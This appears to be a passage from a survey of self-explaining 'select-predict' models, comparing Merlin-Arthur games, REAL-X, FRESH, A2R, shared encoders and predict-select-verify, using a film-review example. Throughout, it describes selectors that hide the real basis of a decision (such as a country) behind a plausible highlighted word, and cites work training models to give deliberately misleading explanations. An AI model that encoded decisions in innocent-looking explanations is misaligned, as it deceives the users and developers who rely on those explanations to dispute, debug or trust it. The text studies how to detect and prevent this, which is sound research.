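The Merlin-Arthur design has trouble with large images, and people find scattered pixels hard to interpret. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) therefore has Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead of pixels. A separate, pretrained network first converts a photograph into scores for a list of named concepts. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 concepts, and Arthur predicts the class from the selected concepts' scores.

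The table compares accuracy on three sets of photos. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, while COCOLogic assigns classes by logical rules about what each photo contains.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Merlin-Arthur with pixels | Merlin-Arthur with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1% | 67.0% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% | 75.4% |

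Soundness with concepts was at least 97.9% on all three datasets, but that figure alone isn't very informative because Arthur can avoid being fooled by answering "Don't know". The pixel version reached 99.7% soundness on ImageNet while classifying only about a third of the images correctly. A weak Morgana would also make soundness look high.

Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data. They also can't easily measure precision for these photographs, because the concept scores are continuous and the same combination rarely occurs twice. They use the theory to motivate the design and don't calculate a guarantee for their results. So although the experiments show that the game can be accurate on real photographs, they don't directly test whether the selected concepts encode the label.

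Using concepts also weakens the guarantee that unselected material can't affect the prediction. The network that produces the scores takes the whole photograph as input, so the score for "mug" might partly depend on the kitchen behind it. Arthur receives only the selected scores, but each can contain information from anywhere in the image.

The researchers tested whether the method reduced reliance on misleading patterns, using artificial scenes in which certain features, such as grey cubes, went with particular classes during training but not in the final test. With no clean training examples, accuracy in the three-class version fell by 5.2 percentage points when the pattern disappeared, compared with 3.7 for a similar network without the game. When 1% of the training examples were clean, accuracy fell by 2.3 points with the game and 4.3 without it. So the game seems to help a model use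 clean examples, but it can't identify a misleading pattern that holds throughout the training data.

### A predictor that can't learn the code

Instead of adding an opponent, a developer can keep the predictor from adapting to the selector. Jethani and colleagues do this in REAL-X by training the predictor in the same way as their evaluator, EVAL-X. For each batch of training examples, the method takes three steps:

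1. It updates the predictor on randomly masked inputs.
2. The selector chooses its own highlights, and the predictor estimates the probability of the correct label from each of them.
3. It updates only the selector, to increase the logarithm of that probability minus a penalty λ for each selected feature.

The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn what they stand for. In the film example, it learns that "disappointed" leaves the chance of a negative review at 50%, and that "Iran" raises it to 90%. The selector can then improve the prediction only by showing the country.

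In a direct test for encoding on the handwritten digits, the separate evaluator did much better with REAL-X's highlights than with BASE-X's. BASE-X uses the same optimisation method but trains both parts jointly, so the comparison suggests that the change in training caused the improvement.

However, REAL-X's own predictor was right 93.8% of the time, seven percentage points more often than the evaluator, even though both had learned from random masks. The selector had probably found highlights that exploited its own predictor's errors.

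Radiologists who compared highlights of chest X-rays ranked REAL-X best, with an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X and 2.85 for INVASE. Its highlights tended to follow the edges of the heart, which doctors use for this diagnosis. This makes the highlights plausible, but the evaluator's test is needed to show that their content is informative.

On the three simulated datasets with a control-flow feature, REAL-X selected that feature for every input, which none of the jointly trained methods did. But it also selected more irrelevant features. These made up 10.7%, 6.3% and 2.6% of its selections on the three datasets, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE and BASE-X.

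### How REAL-X can still encode

Jethani and colleagues conclude that a predictor trained this way can't predict accurately from highlights that omit control-flow features. Puli and colleagues later found that it can. When they limited REAL-X to one feature on simulated data, its choice matched marginal encoding for at least 80% of inputs. When they limited it to one patch in the experiment with coloured patches and animals, it selected the animal that the colour pointed to and left out the colour for every image in the dataset.

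The three-bit example shows why. REAL-X trains its selector to raise the same kind of score that EVAL-X measures, and when the selector can select only one bit, no selector scores higher than the one that hides c.

The same thing can happen without a strict limit. Under REAL-X, the selector that shows c and the relevant bit scores −0.33 − 2λ, and the one that hides c scores −0.44 − λ, so hiding c is better when the penalty λ exceeds about 0.12. Under joint training, hiding c is better with any penalty above zero. REAL-X therefore reduces the incentive to encode but doesn't remove it.

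A developer could allow longer highlights, though these would be somewhat harder to read. Puli and colleagues also suggest training selectors to maximise STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding, but they leave this to future work. Such a selector might learn to exploit errors in the classifiers that estimate the penalty, much as REAL-X's selector seems to exploit its predictor.

FRESH separates the two components in the opposite way. Its predictor is trained on the selector's snippets, but the selector gets no feedback from the predictor, so the two can't learn a shared code.

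But the predictor can still learn any code that the snippets already contain. The selector relies on word scores from a model that has already classified the full text. If that model gives high scores to words that support its own prediction, the snippets may reflect that prediction, as in prediction-based encoding. The predictor would then learn from "disappointed" without ever seeing the country.

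In Jacovi and Goldberg's mask test, FRESH's masks predicted its decisions better than chance, so training in separate stages doesn't prove that the masks carry no information about the decisions. But the test doesn't settle whether FRESH encodes its decisions in the masks.

### A predictor with access to the full text

Two further methods try to stop the predictor from becoming too dependent on a poor selector early in training. The first is A2R ("attention-to-rationale"), from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Its selector gives each part of the text a weight. One predictor receives the whole text with these weights applied, while a second receives only a highlight made from the parts with the highest weights.

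The predictor that sees only the highlight minimises

L_r + λ · JS,

while the selector and the predictor that sees the weighted text minimise

L_a + λ · JS.

L_r and L_a are the two predictors' losses, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much their predicted probabilities differ. After training, the developer discards the predictor that saw the weighted text, so the remaining predictor sees only the highlight.

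The predictor that receives the weighted text helps the model escape interlocking, in which neither the selector nor the predictor can improve alone. A selector stuck on the wrong sentence can lower the loss by shifting some weight to the better one.

In one experiment, researchers tested A2R and the standard model after first training the predictor on only the opening sentences of beer reviews. After ten rounds of this training, A2R's palate highlights had an F1 score of 45.5, compared with 5.5 for the standard model. After twenty rounds, both scored 0.6, so A2R can't always overcome the effect of poor early training.

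In another experiment, they added a comma or full stop to the start of each review as a misleading clue to the label. With the strongest version of the clue, the standard model's F1 score for smell was 3.4, compared with 53.2 for A2R. The gains were smaller on ordinary beer reviews, where F1 rose from 72.8 to 72.9 for appearance, from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate.

All these results concern overlap with human highlights, and A2R doesn't remove the incentive to encode the label. If the selector puts all its weight on one sentence and its choice of sentence signals the label, both predictors can learn this code and make identical, correct predictions, so every term of the loss can reach zero.

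### One encoder for both components

*FR* (Liu et al., 2022) takes a different approach, called folded rationalization. The selector and predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into internal representations. The encoder first processes the full text, and a small selection layer uses the result to choose a highlight. The encoder then processes the highlight from scratch, without the excluded words, and a small prediction layer uses that result to output the label.

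The researchers had noticed that the predictor tends to learn faster than the selector, and so adapts to poor highlights before the selector improves. In the standard model, highlights were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. Sharing an encoder makes the two learn at the same pace without this tuning. It also means the part of the network that reads the highlight has already learned from full texts.

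Their theoretical argument is that such a predictor can't use uninformative words as a code. It has four steps:

1. Adding a word that carries no information about the label shouldn't change an optimal model's prediction.
2. The selector should therefore choose the same original words as before.
3. If so, the added word must leave the encoder's representations of the other words unchanged.
4. Two highlights made up only of uninformative words should then look the same to the encoder, and the predictor can't use them to signal different labels.

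The second step doesn't follow from the first. Adding "today" to "The soup was cold and bland" could make the selector switch from "cold" to "bland" without changing the prediction. The third step has a similar gap, because different internal representations can lead to the same selection. The argument may describe a tendency, but it doesn't prove that the model can't learn a code. It also concerns only uninformative words, so it wouldn't rule out a selector that classifies the review first and then highlights a real sentiment word to match.

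Liu and colleagues report that F1 scores against human highlights rose by up to 10.3% compared with earlier methods. In the experiment that started the selector with a first-word code, sharing the encoder also prevented the collapse seen in the standard model. This is better evidence against encoding than the ordinary F1 scores, because the researchers knew which code they had planted. But the experiment tested only one crude code. A shared encoder might also make a dominant selector easier to learn, since the selector can directly use representations trained to predict the label.

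## What can a user still conclude, and does predicting first help?

None of these training methods proves that the predictor makes the decision, so users often have to interpret a highlight without knowing whether the selector or the predictor decided. A dominant selector interferes with all three things that Jacovi and Goldberg say people want to do with highlights: dispute a decision, debug a model and take advice from it.

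### Disputing, debugging and taking advice

Someone who disputes a decision, for example in a legal case, can argue that the model wrongly ignored something outside the highlight, or that the highlighted text should have led to a different outcome. Neither argument works against the film model that reads the country and then highlights "disappointed" or "interesting" to match. A reviewer who complains that the model ignored the film's subject is mistaken, because the country determined the label. The reviewer could correctly object that "disappointed" is weak evidence, but that wouldn't change how the selector chooses.

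The highlight shows that the predictor outputs "negative" when this selector passes it "disappointed". To challenge the real basis of the decision, the reviewer has to change the text and rerun the whole model, as EST does for graphs. But this requires access to the model, which people affected by a decision seldom have.

Developers use highlights to work out which component caused an error. They blame the selector if the model selected the wrong part of the text, and the predictor if it selected the right part but still gave the wrong label. When the film model mislabels favourable Iran reviews, it selects "disappointed", which is a reasonable word to select, so a developer would blame the predictor even though the fault is in the selector.

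A developer with access to both the selector and the predictor can run a better test. With the mask held fixed, replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" leaves the output negative. When the selector runs again on the changed text, the output turns positive, so the country must affect the prediction through the selector. A strange highlight can also be informative. If a model is accurate on many inputs and its highlights contain only full stops, the selector must be doing most of the classification.

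People who want advice don't know the right answer. Some trust the model and use the highlight to learn which part of the text matters. They would learn from the film model that "disappointed" indicates a negative review, although half of the reviews that contain the word are positive. Others use the highlight to decide how much to trust the model. A sensible word would make them trust the model more, but the highlights look just as sensible in the 100 reviews that it gets wrong. Both groups can still rely on the model's record, which is 90% correct on reviews like these, but the highlight gives them no reason to raise or lower that figure.

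### What people read into a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg draw on social science to explain why these inferences come naturally. An explanation of someone's behaviour has two parts. *Causal attribution* identifies the steps that led to the behaviour, and *social attribution* assigns a purpose to them. People assign purposes readily. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers of an animation attributed emotions and intentions to moving shapes. Someone who sees a few highlighted sentences may likewise assume that the model summarised the text before judging it.

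Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that a highlight might suggest. The table groups them by whether the reader takes the highlight as a summary of the text or as evidence for a decision.

| Claim about the highlighted text | Part of the summary reading | Part of the evidence reading |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the decision | | yes |
| The selector chose it after the decision | | yes |
| It is enough to make the decision | yes | yes |
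| The selector chose it without regard to the decision | yes | |
| The selector chose it before the decision | yes | |
| It includes all the information behind the decision | yes | |
| The pattern of the mask is enough for the predictor | | |
| It explains nothing | | |

The last two claims describe the failures, and few people would assume either. The other six are reasonable, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a select-predict model guarantees none of them, particularly if both components learn from the task's labels.

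If the model works as its designers intended, the selector chooses the highlight before there is a decision. The highlight therefore can't be evidence gathered for that decision, and some of it may support a different one. If the selector instead makes a hidden decision first, the highlight is no longer a neutral summary and may leave out whatever the decision depended on. Training on labels allows both cases, so a user can't assume that the highlight is either evidence gathered for the decision or a neutral summary.

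Whether the highlight is "enough to make the decision" depends on who or what is using it. The word "disappointed" is enough for the film model's predictor, but not for a reader who doesn't know when the selector picks it.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose a stricter standard, *aligned faithfulness*. An explanation meets it if it accurately describes the causes of a decision and the model behaves as people will infer from the explanation. The code that highlights the first word for one class and the last word for the other fails. The predictor did receive only that word, but people will assume that the word's meaning mattered.

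Developers control the steps a model takes but not how people interpret them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think developers should start from the interpretation they expect and then constrain the model to fit it. A select-predict model could fit the reading of its highlight as a summary if its selector were a true summariser with no access to the task, but Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no such model.

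The standard is hard to apply because expectations vary with the user and the task. Jacovi and Goldberg derived their eight claims by argument and did not survey users, so it is unknown how often people make each assumption. Better instructions might correct some misreadings without changing the model.

### Why a sensible highlight is not enough

Requiring highlights that people find convincing would not solve the problem, because an honest model that based its decision on "disappointed" and a dominant selector that based its decision on "Iran" can both highlight "disappointed". Seeing that word gives a user no reason to think one explanation is more likely than the other.

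High accuracy is no reassurance either, since Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained graph models to show misleading explanations without losing much accuracy.

Jacovi and Goldberg would let users judge plausibility once they know the steps behind a decision. A developer who learned that "Iran" had produced a negative label would immediately reject that reasoning, but the highlight "disappointed" hides it.

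### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg propose to reverse the order and call the result *predict-select-verify*. It has three steps:

1. The predictor g reads the full text x and outputs a label, ŷ = g(x).
2. The selector chooses a mask h that should lead the same predictor to the same label.
3. The predictor runs again on the highlight alone, and the highlight is acceptable only if g(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

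For "The soup was cold and bland", the predictor might output "negative" for both the full text and the highlight "cold and bland", so that highlight passes. If it outputs "positive" for the highlight "The soup was", that highlight fails.

The predictor labels the full text before the selector chooses a highlight, so the selector can't determine the label. This rules out a dominant selector in the original sense. Short highlights also can't reduce accuracy, because the prediction doesn't depend on them. The highlight now fits the evidence reading, because the selector chose it after the decision and the predictor gives the same label when it sees only the highlight.

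The guarantee does not extend to the summary reading. Jacovi and Goldberg state that the highlight need not contain all the evidence the predictor considered. Because the predictor reads every word before any are selected, users also lose the one firm assurance that select-predict models gave them, that for a given mask the excluded words could not affect the prediction.

A highlight can therefore still omit a control-flow input. In the three-bit example, where c determines whether the label follows a or b, the prediction from the full input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 is 1. An ideal predictor makes the same prediction from a = 1 alone, so that highlight passes even though it doesn't show the user c, which is the reason a mattered.

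Puli and colleagues show that an explanation without encoding contains all the informative inputs used to produce it. Predict-select-verify doesn't meet this standard, since it deliberately uses the full text to choose a highlight that shows only part of it. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this because users know that the highlight is evidence for a decision already made.

### Choosing among the highlights that pass

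The same text can have many acceptable highlights. A text of 20 words has about a million possible selections. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the smallest selection that preserves a neural network's prediction is NP-complete, even when fixed values replace the words left out. Practical methods therefore produce a reasonably small highlight, which may not be the smallest.

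In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) started with no words and repeatedly added whichever word most increased the probability of the model's original prediction, until the model made that prediction. They applied this to GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word of a text. In a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty, GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality".

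A small highlight can still be trivial. In the long review of the book holder, the single word "nice" would probably pass, and Jacovi and Goldberg concede that it would hardly be useful. They suggest a *contrastive* explanation of why the model chose one label rather than another. The user names the other label and highlights a passage that seems to support it. If the predictor doesn't output that label from the passage, its interpretation of the passage differs from the user's. If it does output that label, a search finds the fewest extra words that restore the original one.

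One of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples is a business article about a flaw in Siemens phones, which a model wrongly labelled as science and technology. Given the article without its title, the model correctly chose "business". Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title brought back the error. A developer learns much more from this than from a list of technical words. Someone disputing the decision also gets a passage that the model itself labels "business", and a person seeking advice can judge whether the added words deserve so much weight. But Jacovi and Goldberg picked the examples by hand and did not test whether the method helps users.

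### How much does the check prove?

The check runs the predictor on a text with most of its words missing. Zheng and colleagues object that such fragments are unlike the texts the predictor was trained on, so its output could be arbitrary. For example, Vafa and colleagues found that when the only word visible to GPT-2 was "the", and it was not in first position, the model's top prediction for the next word was another "the".

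*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that words can preserve a model's prediction without being evidence for it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues gave a model a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" They then removed the least important words of the question one at a time, as long as the answer stayed the same. Only "did" remained, and the model's confidence had risen from 78% to 91%. On a sample of such questions, people's score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw only the remaining words of each question.

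In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) connect this problem to Jacovi and Goldberg's standard. People expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a classifier is trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary, and someone then masks its input word. The model never saw the mask symbol in training, so its output depends largely on factors such as its random starting weights, and an explanation based on that output is also misaligned with what people expect.

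Their remedy is to train the predictor on an extra copy of each text with most of the words randomly masked. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, their best search method could find highlights that preserved all of an ordinary model's confidence. When the same method was used on the retrained model, confidence fell by an average of 14 percentage points. Many highlights had apparently preserved confidence only because the ordinary model behaved erratically on fragments.

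Jacovi and Goldberg took a similar precaution by also training their predictor, a language model that had learned to fill in masked words, on randomly highlighted texts. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, mask anywhere from none to all of the words in half of the training examples. They then use a statistical test to check whether a text masked according to an explanation produces internal representations similar to those of randomly masked texts. A failed test reveals a problem, but they acknowledge that passing can't prove the fragment is similar to the texts the model trained on. The masked-text objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the check on a standard model, but a weaker one if the model has trained on fragments.

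The fragments used in training must be random, though. Bassan and colleagues train one network to output both a prediction from the full input and a highlight. During training, the network also receives its own highlight and learns to make the same prediction from it. On film reviews, the highlights contained 29% of the words and passed 98.1% of the time when the gaps were masked. When the gaps were filled with random words, the highlights contained 50% of the words and passed 95.7% of the time. Accuracy fell by less than one point.

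This training makes a code possible again, because the prediction part of the network can learn what the highlights stand for. On handwritten digits, highlights of about five pixels out of 784 preserved the prediction 99.1% of the time when the other pixels were given random values. Five pixels seem too few to identify a digit, so some of this success may come from a code. The percentage of highlights that preserve the prediction can't show whether it does. If the highlights are a code, the full-text prediction would still be genuine, but a reader couldn't use the highlight as evidence for it.

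### The case for understanding the selector

Zheng and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg about the failures but want selection to come before prediction. They think an explanation should help people understand how the model gets from input to output, which includes how the selector produced the highlight as well as why the highlight led to the label. Developers already accept that the predictor is a black box, so Zheng and colleagues ask which part of the model is interpretable if the selector is one too.

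They tested how predictable two selectors are, one trained by Lei and colleagues' method and one by Bastings and colleagues'. The models graded one-sentence film reviews on a five-point scale. The researchers replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". Graduate students checked 100 of these changes and found that 91 kept the same sentiment. In all 91, the original highlight was still adequate.

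The researchers then looked only at changes that left the model's prediction the same. The highlight still changed in 33.5% of cases for Bastings and colleagues' model and 22.6% for Lei and colleagues'. In Bastings and colleagues' model, the more accurate of the two, over 70% of the words that entered or left the highlight were not the replaced word, and they were often at least five words away from it.

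In a user study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of how a model's highlights responded to such changes. They then tried to pick the model's real highlights from two options in new cases, and were right 45 times out of 80, when guessing would give about 40. So few answers can't rule out modest skill, but the result gives no sign that the students understood the selector.

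Both studies show that the selectors are hard to predict, but not that they make the decision. A selector that switches from "cold" to "bland" after a small change may have two equally good words to choose from. A dominant selector can also be perfectly stable. Replacing "film" with "movie" would never change the highlights of the Iran/Hawaii model, and a student could learn its rule from a few examples. The studies support Zheng and colleagues' complaint that nobody understands these selectors, but they wouldn't identify a dominant one.

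Ellinson and colleagues keep selection first and try to make the mask uninformative. They fill each gap with a value drawn at random from the data instead of leaving it blank. If "interesting" and "disappointed" stand in the same two places in every film review, the random draws put the same words back. The predictor then receives both words whichever one the selector chose, so the choice carries no information and the selector has to show the country.

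Random filling doesn't prevent every code. Suppose each review has one opinion word, which is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable whatever the rating. A selector could judge the review by the country, keep the opinion word if it matches that judgement, and otherwise let a random one replace it. The predictor would then see a matching word 75% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody could detect this from blanks in the text, so users would still need to examine the selector itself.

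### Both proposals on the film reviews

In the set of 1,000 reviews, a predictor trained on full texts and random fragments gives an Iran review a 90% chance of being negative, but only 50% when given just the highlight "disappointed". At 50%, a small error in the predictor can determine whether that highlight passes. If the developer also requires the two probabilities to be close, only highlights that include the country pass.

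In Jacovi and Goldberg's original review, "disappointed" is real evidence, though weaker than "Iran". The invented figures below assume that the predictor treats the words as independent clues, so the odds multiply.

| What the predictor receives | Odds of negative to positive | Chance of negative |
|---|---|---|
| interesting, Iran, disappointed | 6 : 1 | 86% |
| Iran | 9 : 1 | 90% |
| disappointed | 2 : 1 | 67% |
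| interesting | 1 : 3 | 25% |
| interesting, disappointed | 2 : 3 | 40% |
| interesting, Iran | 3 : 1 | 75% |

Both "Iran" and "disappointed" pass, because each leads to "negative". Vafa and colleagues' method would add "Iran" first and stop, which exposes the problem. But a selector trained to imitate human highlights would choose "disappointed", and the user would again see a plausible reason instead of the main one. It is now true that "disappointed" supports a negative label, but the user still can't learn from the highlight that the label would turn positive if the film were about Hawaii.

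A contrastive question works better here. A user who thinks the review is positive might highlight "interesting", and the predictor also gives a positive label from that word alone. Adding "disappointed" raises the chance of a negative label to only 40%, but adding "Iran" raises it to 75%, so the search returns "Iran" as the single word that restores the negative label. Requiring probabilities similar to the full text's would also help, since 67% is well below 86%. Neither method would work if "disappointed" occurred only in Iran reviews, because the predictor could then treat the two words as interchangeable.

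Zheng and colleagues' approach would expose the model immediately if someone could read the selector's rule, but such a rule is difficult to read in a neural network. Zheng and colleagues say no standard method exists for interpreting this kind of selector, so they studied only its inputs and outputs.

A developer could instead write a simple selector by hand, for example one that keeps every place name and every opinion word. For this review it would show "interesting", "Iran" and "disappointed", whatever the label. The user would see that the predictor had access to the country, but not how much weight the predictor gave it. Running the predictor on parts of the highlight, as in the table, could then reveal that weight, so the two proposals can work together.

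The drawback is that whoever writes the rule has to anticipate what matters. If the rule kept only opinion words, accuracy on the 1,000 reviews would fall from 90% to 50%, because the predictor could no longer use the country. A developer who considers the country an unacceptable reason for a rating might choose that rule anyway.
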